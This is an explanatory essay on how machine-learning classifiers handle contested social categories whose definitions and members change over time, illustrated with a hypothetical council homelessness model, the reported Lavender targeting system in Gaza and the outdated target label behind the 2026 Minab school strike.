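# How AI systems should handle contested social categories that change over time

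## What makes a social category contested, and what can change

A social category is a label people use to classify other people, such as refugee, combatant, disabled, high risk or woman. Governments, armies, hospitals and companies attach consequences to these categories, and many now leave part of the classification to software. The software learns from past cases, so it repeats whatever definitions were current when those cases were labelled. For some categories, people agree on who belongs and the answer stays the same. Other categories are contested, meaning that informed people disagree about who properly belongs. More data alone cannot settle the disagreement, because it is about how to interpret the data. Who belongs in a contested category also tends to change over time, through legislation, court rulings, revised forms and shifts in ordinary speech.

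Being overweight is a mild example. In 1903 two American insurance bodies, the Society of Actuaries and the Association of Life Insurance Medical Directors, defined it as weighing more than the average insured person of the same age, height and sex. In 1998 the World Health Organization set the threshold at a body mass index (weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) of 25. The philosopher Ian Hacking gives both definitions in his London Review of Books essay *Making Up People* (2006). A woman who has an index of 24 and weighs slightly more than the average insured woman of her age and height is overweight under the first definition but not the second.

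### From a person to a decision

A classifier works from features, which are recorded facts about a person, such as age, address history, purchases or the pixels of a photograph. Its developers train it on past cases that pair features with a label, the category somebody recorded for that person. Given a new set of features, the model produces a score, often a number between 0 and 1. The operator chooses a cut-off, and the system treats everyone who scores above it as a member of the category. This leads to an action, such as a letter, a loan refusal or a home visit.

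The usual measures of accuracy treat the label as the truth. In *The Fairness Field Guide*, Carey and Wu (2022) write Y for the actual class and Ŷ for the predicted one, and define a false positive as a case where Ŷ is 1 and Y is 0. Any error in Y therefore affects every error rate calculated from Y and Ŷ. They open with a case where the label was badly flawed. A health tool that US providers apply to roughly 200 million people a year predicted the cost of a patient's care and used that as a measure of how sick the patient was. Black patients tended to spend less because they faced more barriers to getting care. Black patients made up 17.7% of the people the tool picked for extra help, and the researchers who studied it calculated that correcting the bias would raise the share to 46.5%.

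*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) describes the general problem that systems often use constructs nobody can observe directly, such as socioeconomic status or risk of reoffending, and must infer them from observable properties. The paper traces many of the harms in the fairness literature to a mismatch between the construct and the properties used to infer it.

The correct label can be written as y = d_t(s_t), where s_t is the person's situation at time t and d_t is the definition then in force, which assigns a category to each situation. The model has direct access to neither s_t nor d_t. It gets features, which are a partial record of s_t, and its developers hope that its output matches the label d_t would have given. *Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions* (Lamaakal, 2026) sets up the problem in much the same way. A "concept program"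 assigns the label from everything the organisation knows, while the deployed model approximates that program from the smaller set of facts available when it must predict.

### Four changes in one small case

A hypothetical city council offers housing help to people it counts as homeless. Its rule covers anyone who sleeps outdoors or in a shelter. Marta lost her flat two months ago and sleeps on a friend's sofa, so under the rule she is not homeless. The council also uses a model that scores residents based on rent arrears, changes of postal address and shelter stays. Marta scores 0.55, below the cut-off of 0.6, so nobody from the council calls her.

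Suppose the friend moves abroad and Marta goes to a shelter. Her situation s_t has changed while d_t has stayed the same, so the correct label is now "homeless". Last month's database entry was right when it was entered but is wrong today, which makes it an outdated label.

The definition might instead change while Marta stays on the sofa. The council votes to count anyone without a settled home of their own as homeless, and she becomes homeless when the new rule takes effect, although her situation is the same. Every past case like hers now has the wrong label for training purposes, even though the clerks who entered those labels made no mistake.

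A third possibility is that the people and the rule stay the same, but the model's features stop tracking people's situations. For example, if the shelters stop taking names, a man who sleeps in one every night is still homeless, but his stays, which used to raise his score, no longer reach the database, and the model rates him as housed.

Finally, the operator might lower the cut-off from 0.6 to 0.5 because the council has hired more caseworkers. Marta, whose score is 0.55, now gets a call. She is still not homeless under the old rule, so the call counts as a false positive, though she may welcome it.

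For Marta, the call is the same whether it follows a new cut-off or a new definition (once the council has retrained the model). The changes differ in who decides them and what needs repair. An outdated label requires reassessing one person, a new definition requires going back through the archive, and lost features require finding other evidence. One official can change a cut-off in an afternoon, often without the publicity that a vote on the definition would attract. For a category such as "high risk", the difference nearly disappears. The score may be all that determines who belongs to the group, in which case moving the cut-off changes the definition.

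### What statistics can and cannot detect

Engineers file most of this under concept drift, a change over time in the relation between features and the correct label. The formal definition is wider. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Robust Stream Classification using Time Neutralising Decision Trees*, state it as

P_t(X,Y) ≠ P_t+1(X,Y)

where X stands for the features, Y for the label, and P_t(X,Y) for the probability of each combination of the two at time t. Drift has occurred if those probabilities differ from one time step to the next. Since P(X,Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X), the change must lie in at least one of two places. A change in P(X) means that the mix of cases has altered, as when more people with rent arrears come onto the council's books. A change in P(Y|X) means that people with the same features now tend to get a different label. The first kind goes by the name of covariate shift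 or virtual drift, the second by real drift, and it is the second that typically forces retraining.

The timing of change also varies. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) distinguishes abrupt drift, where one pattern replaces another at once; gradual drift, where old and new patterns coexist for a while; and incremental drift, where a single pattern changes continuously. Even when a statute changes a category overnight on its commencement date, the labels will drift gradually, because some offices will go on using the old forms for months.

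A change in how often a label is applied does not show whether the people changed or the rule did. Suppose the council has 1,000 residents on file, and 100 of them have had two changes of address in a year and no tenancy. Last year clerks labelled 40 of those 100 as homeless, and this year they label 70. The share of residents with this pattern, P(X), is 0.1 in both years, but the share of those residents labelled homeless, P(Y|X), has risen from 0.4 to 0.7. Perhaps thirty people who had been staying with friends moved into shelters that no longer take names. Or perhaps nobody moved, and the council widened its rule to include thirty people staying with friends. Both accounts produce the same table of counts, so no test computed from that table can distinguish them, even with a larger sample.

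In *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026) argue that drifts with quite different origins may look the same in P(X,Y), the joint distribution of inputs and labels, and still call for different responses. They model data as the output of a set of mechanisms, each producing one variable from its causes, and classify drift by which mechanism has changed. "Target drift" is a change in the mechanism that generates the label. In their simulations the various drifts did leave distinct statistical traces, so an analyst who knows the causal structure and has measured the right variables may be able to tell them apart. With a contested category, the most important variable, such as where Marta slept, is often missing from the file.

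Several tools can partly answer the question. *Explaining Concept Drift through the Evolution of Group Counterfactuals* (2025) describes a method that correctly identified a relabelling in a constructed dataset where two clusters of points swapped labels without moving. The method can distinguish a change in P(Y|X) from a change in P(X), but not a new rule from a new situation that the features fail to record. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) lists attributing drift to a mechanism as an open problem, and adds that standard two-sample tests cannot test conditional probabilities directly. Detectors that run without labels are even more limited because, as Gower-Winter and Krempl observe, they can register only changes in P(X). If the council adopts a new rule and its clerks go on labelling by the old one, the recorded data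 show no drift, so monitoring raises no alert even though the correct answers have changed.

Autism counts show the same ambiguity outside software. The first large, well-designed count, in the London district of Camberwell, found 4.5 autistic children per 10,000. By 2006, national surveys in the United States were reporting 57 per 10,000. Hacking notes in the London Review of Books that people still argued over whether autism had become more common or whether doctors had broadened the definition and grown more alert to it. He has no such doubt that obesity has immensely increased. This is probably because obesity is defined by a number, so anyone who has the old heights and weights can apply the new definition to them, whereas a bare autism diagnosis from 1970 doesn't include enough about the child for anyone to diagnose again.

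Organisations should therefore keep a fuller record of each situation than the features provide, along with the text and date of the definition behind each label. Training sets commonly lack both. Lamaakal shows how an organisation benefits from having them. If a bank's rule for suspicious transactions drops from amounts over 5,000 to amounts over 3,000, only the transactions in between can change label, and the bank can find them without waiting for the model to fail. Across a benchmark of such revisions, his method reprocessed 14.7% of the historical records and took 179 seconds on average, against 993 for relabelling and retraining on everything, and the repaired models reached 92.3% accuracy. Those savings depend on rules that a computer can execute. Where a revision needs judgement, the method sends the affected records to human annotators, and for contested categories those records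 may be most of the archive.

### Essentially contested concepts

So far the formula has assumed that somebody can say which definition is in force. Philosophers have given reasons to doubt this, and the best known come from W. B. Gallie. In *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), he imagined a sporting championship with no scores, no judges and no closing date. Each team has its own style, one relying on speed, another on direction, and each team's supporters think it plays the game best. Everyone accepts that the team with the largest and loudest following is in effect the champion, but the other teams' supporters do not concede that it plays best, and they keep trying to win people over.

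Gallie thought that art, democracy, social justice and "a Christian life" work roughly like this, and he set out conditions for such concepts. People use the concept to credit some valued achievement. The achievement is complex, so people can reasonably rank its parts in different orders, and it can change in ways that nobody can predict. Each party knows that others contest its use of the concept and has some grasp of their criteria. Gallie added two conditions to distinguish such a concept from one that is merely confused. All parties must trace the concept to an exemplar whose authority they accept, and their rivalry must plausibly help to sustain or develop what the exemplar achieved. He argued that these disputes are genuine because respectable arguments and evidence sustain them, even though no argument resolves them.

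Many categories that AI systems handle only partly meet Gallie's conditions. "Combatant" and "high risk" don't credit anyone with an achievement, and Gallie suspected that no purely descriptive concept would meet the others. These categories do share the structure he described, in which a complex thing has parts that informed people weigh differently. With homelessness, for example, one person gives more weight to exposure to the weather, and another to having no door of one's own to lock.

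This changes what disagreement in a dataset means. Suppose three annotators call Marta homeless, two do not, and the dataset stores "homeless". The stored label is Gallie's effective champion, the side with more support among those five people. The two dissenting answers are not errors in the way that a misread thermometer is. Keeping every annotator's answer, with the guidance each one followed, preserves the dispute for later users. Gallie's worry that a dispute may come from confusing two ideas also suggests a check. The council can store "sleeps outdoors or in a shelter" and "has no settled home" in separate columns. If the annotators had only confused the two, the disagreement should stop. If people still argue about which column should count as "homeless" and qualify someone for housing, the category is contested.

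### Open texture

In 1945, the Austrian philosopher Friedrich Waismann pointed to a different gap, which he called open texture. Most empirical concepts, he wrote, "are not delimited in all possible directions". *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) quotes his examples. In one, someone checks that there is a cat next door, and the animal later grows to a gigantic size or comes back from the dead. In another, chemists find a substance that passes every test for gold but emits a new kind of radiation. Nothing in the past use of "cat" or "gold" settles whether the word still applies.

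A closer example is "mother", which Shapiro and Roberts take from a dictionary of philosophy by Simon Blackburn. For a long time speakers could assume that the woman who produced the egg also carried the child. Reproductive medicine separated the two roles, and the word's existing meaning did not settle how to apply it in the new cases. Speakers can decide these cases one way or the other, let the word take on several senses, or coin new terms such as "gestational mother".

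H. L. A. Hart brought the idea into legal theory in *The Concept of Law* (1961). A rule that bans vehicles from a park plainly covers a motor car, but it is unclear whether it covers a toy car with an electric motor. Hart held that in such cases the words of the rule do not determine the answer, and an official has to choose based on the rule's purpose.

A labelled dataset contains the cases that had come up by the time somebody assembled it. When a new sort of case arrives, there may be no correct label for the model to have learned, since d_t is undefined for that case until someone with authority extends it, but the model will still return a score. Longer annotation guidelines help with the gaps their writers foresaw, but Waismann's point was that nobody foresees all of them. Ben-Yami complains in *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* that Waismann does not satisfactorily separate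 questions about meaning from questions about knowledge. The two need different remedies in a database. If the council does not know where Marta slept, it can ask her, but her answers will not fill the gap if its rule doesn't cover people who live in vans.

### Looping effects

Gallie and Waismann both describe changes in the definition of a category, whereas Hacking describes changes in the people it classifies. In *Kinds of People* (2006), a lecture to the British Academy, he called these people "moving targets" because studying them changes them, so they are no longer quite the kind of people that investigators first described. He named this the looping effect.

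Hacking's main case is multiple personality, which a few American psychiatrists began to diagnose around 1970. Early patients had two or three personalities, but within a decade the average was 17. Clinics, training weekends and television talk shows spread a picture of what a "multiple" was like. Patients came to match that picture, therapists drew out more personalities, and the new symptoms became part of the diagnosis. Hacking writes in the London Review of Books that by 1991 there were bars for people with split personalities, though five years earlier he had said such bars could never exist. People also push back against the way they are classified. Gay men and lesbians took control of a classification that doctors had written for them, and some autistic adults reject the word "disorder".

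In *Hacking on Looping Effects and Kinds of People*, Jonathan Tsou (2025) accepts that looping effects occur but disputes how common they are. He separates two claims that Hacking treated as one: that people react to being classified, and that the classification then needs revision. The first is nearly always true, but the second does not follow from it. A classification needs revision only when many of the people in it change in the same direction, and by enough that the old criteria no longer fit. A diagnosis of Down syndrome, for example, changes a person's life but not the extra chromosome. Tsou's narrower version is safer to apply to AI systems because it means investigating whether looping occurs in each category. The most susceptible categories would be those defined by behaviour or self-description, with no stable biological basis.

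Looping means that today's label helps produce tomorrow's situation, and that enough such changes lead someone to rewrite the definition. A training set gathered before the system went into use describes people who had not yet received its labels. In the causal scheme of Barboza and colleagues, a change in how labels arise alters only P(Y|X) if the label has no effect on any feature, but can alter both P(Y|X) and P(X) once labels influence features. Machine-learning researchers study a closely related effect called performative prediction, in which acting on a forecast changes the outcome it forecasts.

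### Vague boundaries and disputed ones

Doubt about where a category ends comes in at least two forms that look alike in a model's output. One is vagueness, where everybody recognises the borderline cases as borderline. Mark Sainsbury went further in *Concepts without boundaries* (1990) and argued that vague concepts classify without setting any boundaries. People can still often draw a line for practical purposes. Shapiro and Roberts give the example of agreeing to call a man tall if he is at least 1.835 metres, and few would object if the figure were a centimetre lower.

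People can dispute a boundary even when each side draws it precisely. The insurers' rule and the World Health Organization's rule both give a definite answer for the woman with an index of 24, and the answers conflict. Vagueness and dispute often occur together, and Gallie described contested concepts as persistently vague, since one proper use gives no sure guide to the next. The two should still produce different patterns in the labels. If a boundary is vague, individual annotators should hesitate over the middle cases and contradict their own earlier answers. In a dispute, each annotator should be confident and consistent, but the group should divide into camps. Averaging the labels gives a score near 0.5 in both cases, and also when annotators simply lack facts about the person.

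The council's new rule could run into either problem. If it covers people who stay with friends "temporarily", nobody can say on which night a stay stops being temporary, but the council can set a limit of 28 nights without much protest. Someone who thinks that a person with a roof over her head is not homeless will object to Marta's place on the list whatever the limit is, and a more exact rule would only make it clearer what they are objecting to.

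## Combatants and the Lavender system in Gaza

In war, how an army classifies a person can determine whether its pilots may kill him. International humanitarian law, the treaties and custom that govern the conduct of war, requires armies to distinguish fighters from civilians and to attack only fighters and other military targets. State soldiers are fairly easy to recognise because they wear uniforms and national law determines who has enlisted. Members of Hamas are harder to classify because, when the Gaza war began in October 2023, the group had a military wing but also governed the territory and employed police officers, clerks and rescue workers. According to several Israeli intelligence officers, the Israeli military used a machine-learning system named Lavender to identify suspected fighters in a population of 2.3 million. The military denies that Lavender selects targets.

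### Who counts as a fighter

The treaties protect civilians from direct attack except while they "take a direct part in hostilities", but they do not define direct participation. Between 2003 and 2008 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes this body of law, held five meetings of legal experts on the question. Its legal adviser then set out the organisation's position in *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (Melzer, 2009), which gives ten non-binding recommendations.

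When one side in a conflict is not a state, Melzer sorts the people on that side by what they do. Members of its organised armed group are those with a "continuous combat function", a lasting role in the group that involves taking a direct part in hostilities. They lose their protection for as long as they keep that role, even on days when they do not fight. A recruit whom the group has trained and equipped to fight can count as a member before his first hostile act.

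Everyone else is a civilian. A civilian who joins the fighting loses protection only during a specific act, including preparing for it and travelling there and back. The act must be likely to harm the enemy's military operations, or to kill or injure protected people or destroy protected objects. That harm must result directly from the act, or from a coordinated operation of which the act is an integral part. The act must also be designed to help one side and harm the other. A farmer who helps to ambush a patrol one night can lawfully be targeted from the time he starts preparing until he gets home, when he regains his protection. If he does this repeatedly, his conduct may show that he has a continuous function.

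Many people who work for an armed movement are civilians under this test. Melzer's examples include recruiters, financiers, propagandists, and people who make or smuggle weapons without taking part in a particular operation. He separates a movement's armed wing from its political and humanitarian wings, and he rejects family ties, "abstract affiliation" and other unreliable criteria for membership in the armed wing. He does not discuss Hamas's police, but he counts state police as armed forces if they in fact take on that function. By the same reasoning, a Gazan traffic officer would be a civilian, while an officer whose regular duties include fighting beside the military wing would be a member of it. If doubt remains, an attacker must presume that the person is protected.

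In 2006, Israel's High Court held instead that members of independent Palestinian armed groups operating under occupation were civilians, but that a man who joins such a group and commits a chain of hostile acts, with short rests between them, loses his immunity for the whole chain. The result for a full-time fighter is much the same as under Melzer's test, but the result for someone who fights a few times a year depends heavily on how long a rest can be and still count as short.

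### Objections from states and military lawyers

Military lawyers object that the ICRC drew the category too narrowly. Maddocks (2024), a former British Army lawyer who now teaches at the US military academy at West Point, makes this case in *A Living Document*. A man who builds roadside bombs full time for an armed group may be essential to its ability to fight, but under the ICRC's test he is still a civilian unless he builds them for a specific operation or does something else that counts as direct participation. The test also treats the two sides unequally. An army's trained soldiers are lawful targets even if they work in logistics or intelligence, while people who do the same jobs for an armed group are protected.

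The United States had been at war continuously for more than fifteen years by 2017 (Krebsbach, 2017, *Totality of the Circumstances*), and it has adopted a broader test of membership. The Department of Defense's *Law of War Manual* counts people as members if they perform tasks like those of combat, combat support or combat service support roles in a state's army. Its indicators of membership include using safe houses closed to outsiders and travelling with members to remote places. A person who substantially supports a group's operations can be "constructively" part of it without having joined.

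Maddocks thinks the general approach is reasonable but the indicators cover too many people. Several come from American court cases about whom the government could detain at Guantanamo Bay, and the power to detain someone is often broader than the power to kill him. Where an armed group governs territory, residents may have little choice about using its buildings or roads. The *Manual* also lacks any warning that some groups have political or social wings that deliver public services and whose staff remain civilians.

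The tests also differ over people who have left the group. The ICRC accepts as evidence conduct such as lasting physical distance from the group and a return to civilian life. The *Manual* puts the burden on the person to show that he has "unambiguously ceased" to be a member. Maddocks points out that someone who still lives under the group's rule may be unable to show this.

An army therefore has to choose a definition before it can label anyone for a training set. That choice may change how the bomb maker and the former fighter are labeled, even if intelligence officers know everything about them.

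### Lavender as +972 and Local Call described it

The main public account is *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation that +972 Magazine published with its Hebrew-language sister site, Local Call. It draws on information from six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and used AI to generate targets.

According to the officers, the army first changed its own category of "human target", meaning someone it may kill at home even with civilians nearby. The term used to cover only senior commanders, and officers spent a long time building the case against each one. After Hamas-led militants killed around 1,200 people in southern Israel and abducted 240 on 7 October 2023, the army extended the term to every operative of Hamas's military wing, regardless of rank. The list of targets grew from a few dozen names to tens of thousands. Israeli intelligence had not routinely tracked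 junior operatives, so it did not know who most of them were.

Lavender was meant to fill that gap. Its developers gave it data about known operatives of Hamas and of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. The system learned which features they shared and looked for those features in surveillance data on most of Gaza's residents. It gave almost every resident a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. The commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, wrote a book that recommends such a machine without naming Lavender. Abraham takes examples of possible features from that book, including sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often.

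About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected. They judged the system 90% accurate, and the army then authorised officers to adopt its lists without examining the underlying intelligence. Four of the six officers said Lavender marked some 37,000 people. One of them, a senior officer whom Abraham calls B., said this was the peak and that the number changed constantly.

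B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, checking that the target was a man, often by listening to a voice. The military wings have no women in their ranks, so a woman on the list was probably a mistake. This check could not distinguish a militant from a male police officer or from a man who had been given a militant's phone. B. said most of Lavender's mistakes happened because a target had given his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger, and the army then bombed the person carrying it.

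A separate program alerted officers when a marked man entered his family's house, and they usually attacked him there. Two officers said that in the first weeks of the war the army permitted killing up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior operative. A wrong label could therefore lead to the deaths of everyone in the building.

### What "90% accurate" means

The sample check measured precision, the share of flagged people who belong to the category. The checkers must apply some definition of the category to each name. If the definition changes, the percentage changes, even though the list of names stays the same.

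In a hypothetical list of 100 men flagged by a system like Lavender, 60 fight for Hamas's military wing. Another 30 are police officers or civil defence workers (who put out fires and dig survivors out of rubble). The Hamas government pays them, but they do not fight. The last ten have no connection to Hamas. A checker who asks whether each man works for Hamas would report that the system is 90% accurate, while one who asks whether each man has a continuous combat function would report 60%. Both would be applying their standard correctly, but under the second standard 40 of the men are civilians, four times as many as under the first.

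If 10% of the 37,000 names that Abraham's sources describe are wrong, that is 3,700 people, and if 40% are wrong, it is 14,800. The 40% comes from the invented list, since Abraham gives no breakdown of the real one. A larger sample would not have closed this gap, because sampling error accounts for little of it. With 300 names, a result of 90% has a margin of sampling error of about 3.5 percentage points either way, while the two definitions in the example give results thirty points apart.

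It is unclear which definition the real checkers used. Abraham describes the check as measuring people's affiliation with Hamas, but reports elsewhere that the other 10% were not members of its military wing. A civil defence worker could count as affiliated with Hamas without belonging to its military wing. The checkers may also have shared the assumptions of whoever labelled the training data. If both groups regarded rescue workers as operatives, a rescue worker on the list would have counted as a correct identification, and the check could not have shown that the definition was wrong.

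The 20-second review would have changed little. If three of the ten unconnected people on the invented list were women, the reviewer would remove them. Accuracy by the stricter definition would then rise only from 60% to about 62%, because the police officers and rescue workers are all men and would stay on the list.

The 90% figure also does not measure how many operatives the system missed, and it applies only to the cut-off in force when the staff drew the sample. It does not limit how many people an army attacks, either. In *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, an opinion essay for +972, Ben Daniel (2026) argues that accuracy is not the same as restraint, because a more precise system can make far more strikes possible. At 90% accuracy, the number of errors grows with the number of names, from 10 in a list of 100 to 1,000 in a list of 10,000.

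### A lower cut-off and a wider definition

Abraham's sources describe two ways the list grew. B. said that when the army ran short of targets, it attacked "at a lower threshold", and that superiors constantly pressed for more targets. He also said that the army sometimes defined "Hamas operative" more broadly, and the machine then began to list police officers and civil defence staff. He thought it a shame to waste bombs on them, since they helped the Hamas government but did not really endanger soldiers.

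A longer invented list shows the difference between the two more clearly. Suppose the 100 men all scored above a cut-off of 80, and lowering it to 70 adds another 100 men, about whom the evidence is weaker.

| Cut-off | Men flagged | Fighters | Police or civil defence | No connection | Accuracy if only fighters count | Accuracy if all Hamas employees count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 100 | 60 | 30 | 10 | 60% | 90% |
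| 70 | 200 | 100 | 60 | 40 | 50% | 80% |

Lowering the cut-off reduces accuracy under either definition, so an army that drew a fresh sample would notice the loss. Widening the definition while keeping the cut-off at 80 raises the reported accuracy from 60% to 90%, and someone who saw only the two percentages would conclude that the engineers had improved the model.

Lowering the cut-off and widening the definition also raise different legal questions. An officer who lowers the cut-off accepts weaker evidence that a man belongs to the same category as before, which raises the question of how much doubt the law allows before an attack. An officer who widens the definition claims that a different set of people are lawful targets. If rescue workers are civilians, no amount of evidence about a rescue worker's job can justify that claim. A military lawyer could object to either decision, but would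 first need to know which one the army had made.

B. said the changing totals depended on "where you set the bar of what a Hamas operative is", which could refer to the cut-off score, the rule for who counts as an operative, or both. He does not explain how a broader definition reached the software. The developers might have retrained the model on new labels, or somebody might have removed a filter that kept police officers off the list. The rule may also have stayed the same, while a lower cut-off alone let in more people whose phone records resembled a militant's. Abraham reports that police and civil defence workers sometimes had communication patterns similar to militants'.

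The definition may have been loose from the start. Another source, who had worked with the data science team that trained Lavender, told Abraham that the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, among them civil defence workers. He did not consider them militants. He was also concerned that a model trained on their records would treat a rescue worker's communication habits as signs of militancy and give high scores to other civilians with similar habits. These might include ambulance drivers, or anyone else whose job involves many calls to the emergency services.

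Raising the cut-off would not reliably correct this, because a rescue worker who closely resembles those in the training data may score 95, higher than a fighter who rarely uses a phone. The developers would have to remove or correct the labels, retrain the model and recheck everyone it had marked. This part of the account rests on one person's testimony, but the army could easily check it by looking up the occupations of the people in the training set.

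Some cases would be hard under any stated rule. One source asked whether a man who takes no salary from Hamas but helps it "with all sorts of things" is an operative, and whether a former member still is. The ICRC's test concerns what each man does now and whether he does it continuously. Phone contacts and addresses are indirect evidence of that at best. They show whom a man knows, and a great many people in a territory governed by Hamas had reason to know someone in Hamas.

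### The Israeli military's account

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject this description of Lavender. On a page published in June 2024 and last updated on 19 October 2026, they describe it as a general-purpose database that organises and cross-references existing intelligence about operatives of armed organisations in Gaza (IDF, 2024). They say that intelligence analysts had already gathered, assessed and categorised this material, and that staff regularly update the database and verify its data. They also say that it is not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army may attack, and that a person's presence in it is not enough to identify him as a target.

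The IDF say that a human analyst instead makes the identification and must follow a standing procedure of the Intelligence Directorate. The procedure treats people as lawful targets if they belong to an organised armed group, "like Hamas's military wing", or take a direct part in hostilities. An authorised intelligence officer must approve the analyst's conclusion. An operational commander then decides whether to strike, after consulting other professionals and considering the law. IDF rules also require a separate assessment of the military advantage and expected civilian harm for each strike, and forbid strikes on whole categories of people without one. The IDF say the tools reduce errors, produce only intelligence that an analyst could obtain without them, and are never the sole basis for a target.

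The military gave +972 a similar answer in April 2024. Its spokesperson denied that there was a kill list like the one the officers described, called the systems "auxiliary tools", and said that an analyst must examine each target independently.

The IDF has since had to respond to further testimony. Abraham and Szor's *‘NAZA’* (2026) introduces their documentary of the same name, for which they interviewed 24 Israeli soldiers, most of them intelligence officers. The IDF answered that nobody can verify who the anonymous witnesses are or whether they served. *IDF* (2026), by the Israeli news channel i24NEWS, reports a military official's claim that targeting has seven stages and that all the interviewees worked in the first and had no access to the rest. Ben Kimon's *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film* (2026) covers a longer rebuttal, in which the military again denied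 letting AI select targets.

### What the two accounts dispute

The IDF and Abraham's sources agree that intelligence analysts use Lavender, which holds data about suspected members of armed groups. They also agree that not everyone in it is a lawful target. The IDF say that inclusion alone proves nothing, and Abraham's sources say that about one in ten people marked by the system were marked in error. They disagree about what happened between Lavender producing a name and a commander approving a strike.

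Much of the IDF's page describes what the rules require, while the officers describe what they and their colleagues did. An army can have a strict procedure and ignore it under pressure, so parts of both accounts could be true. But the IDF also says that in practice an analyst always identifies the target, which is incompatible with B.'s statement that he had "zero added value as a human". Computer logs could show who is right, because they would record how long analysts kept each file open, whether they consulted the underlying intelligence, and how often they rejected a name. On the invented list, a careful analyst applying the ICRC's test would reject about 40 of every 100 names. If the real analysts rejected almost none, then either the list was far more accurate than Abraham's sources say or the review was a formality. An outside team could find out which by rechecking a sample of the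 approved names.

The accounts also conflict over what kind of software Lavender is. Abraham's sources describe a model that scores people, while the IDF describes a database and doesn't mention scores or cut-offs. Abraham obtained slides from a 2023 lecture by the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre, which show a machine that learns the features of known operatives and rates other Palestinians by their similarity to them. In the lecture, the officer spoke of ranking the results and setting a threshold, and added that people make the decisions. The lecture supports the claim that the army had such a tool before the war, but Abraham presents it as evidence of systems like Lavender and does not report that the officer used the name. Lavender's technical documents and stored outputs would show whether it scored people, how many it marked, and when anyone changed the cut-off.

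To settle what "operative" meant, investigators would need the dated instructions given to the people who labelled the training data. They would also need the records of the sample check, including the standard the checkers applied to each name and the total they reached. The IDF's procedure refers to members of Hamas's military wing but leaves open whether a bomb maker, a cook or an armed police officer is a member. The ICRC and the US Department of Defense would give different answers for at least some of them. The IDF's page includes neither the full procedure nor any error rates.

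Until such records become public, readers have to weigh testimony against denial. The testimony of six officers with first-hand experience is substantial evidence, particularly since some of them defended the system. B., for example, said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days before. But there are fewer independent accounts than the amount of coverage suggests. Fortune (2024) noted that +972 had shared its sources' accounts with the Guardian, so the Guardian's report does not independently confirm them. Abraham and Szor had already published some of the film's testimony in earlier articles, so its 24 witnesses may include some of the original six.

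The officers also differ about timing. One told Abraham that the army bombed junior militants on a large scale for only a week or two at the start of the war. Others said that the army approved the use of Lavender's lists about two weeks in and began tracking everyone it had marked some weeks later. Abraham says in a later +972 Magazine podcast, *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, that for many months the only supervision was still a check of the target's sex and an estimate of civilian casualties. If the first officer is right, far fewer people died because of Lavender's labels than the figure of 37,000 might suggest. Comparing strike records with the list would show how many did.

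The military's point about the seven stages has some merit. An intelligence officer may not know what lawyers and commanders discussed later, so his testimony is weaker on whether anyone weighed the expected civilian deaths than on how a man was labeled an operative, which happens in the first stage. If officials at the later stages treated that label as settled and considered only the weapon, the timing and the number of bystanders, a police officer wrongly marked at the beginning would have stayed marked through all seven.

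Legal assessments of Lavender depend heavily on these facts. *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak on the German news site netzpolitik.org, discusses an analysis that found that Lavender violated humanitarian law. That finding is much easier to defend if officers approved each name in 20 seconds than if an analyst established each man's role from separate evidence.

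## The Minab school strike and an outdated military label

At least two missiles hit a primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran. American target records listed the building as part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the force that reports to Iran's supreme leader. That label had once been correct, but it became outdated because the building changed while the definition stayed the same. Nobody in the Minab case disputes what a school is, whereas the argument over Lavender is partly about what "operative" meant.

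### From naval base to school

In 2013 the building still stood inside the naval compound. The New York Times (2026) used satellite images to find that it was separated from the base between 2013 and 2016. In those years the watchtowers came down, three public entrances opened, and a sports field appeared on the asphalt. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* dates the dividing wall to mid-2015 at the latest and the painted murals to 2018 at the latest. The school also had a website with dozens of photographs of its pupils and an entry in a local business directory.

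The school belonged to a network affiliated with the Guard, and some of its pupils were the children of officers at the base. These ties did not make the school a military target, and there is no sign that American officers thought they did. A US official quoted in the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) said the people who develop targets did not know that the building was a school.

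According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool, but the tool had no link to the official target database. Staff reviewed the site several times after that without updating the entry. In a letter to the defense secretary, Senator Tim Kaine complained that the school "continued to be revalidated" as a legitimate target and asked what procedure analysts have for reporting such concerns (Kaine, 2026).

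The last chance to correct the entry came just before the war. Three people told CNN that Pentagon leaders were pressing junior officers for targets. According to 袁 (2026), *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告*, a summary of CNN's report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, analysts first updated the mobile targets that most threatened American forces, such as missile launchers and aircraft. Many lower-priority entries were still out of date when the bombing began, some by ten years. By the same account, the Defense Intelligence Agency sent the entry for the Minab building, still labeled as military, to US Central Command, the headquarters running the war, and officers there turned it into coordinates for a missile.

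On the morning of the strike, staff heard that bombs were falling on Tehran and began phoning parents to ask them to collect their children. The first explosion at the school reportedly came between about 10:45 and 11:20.

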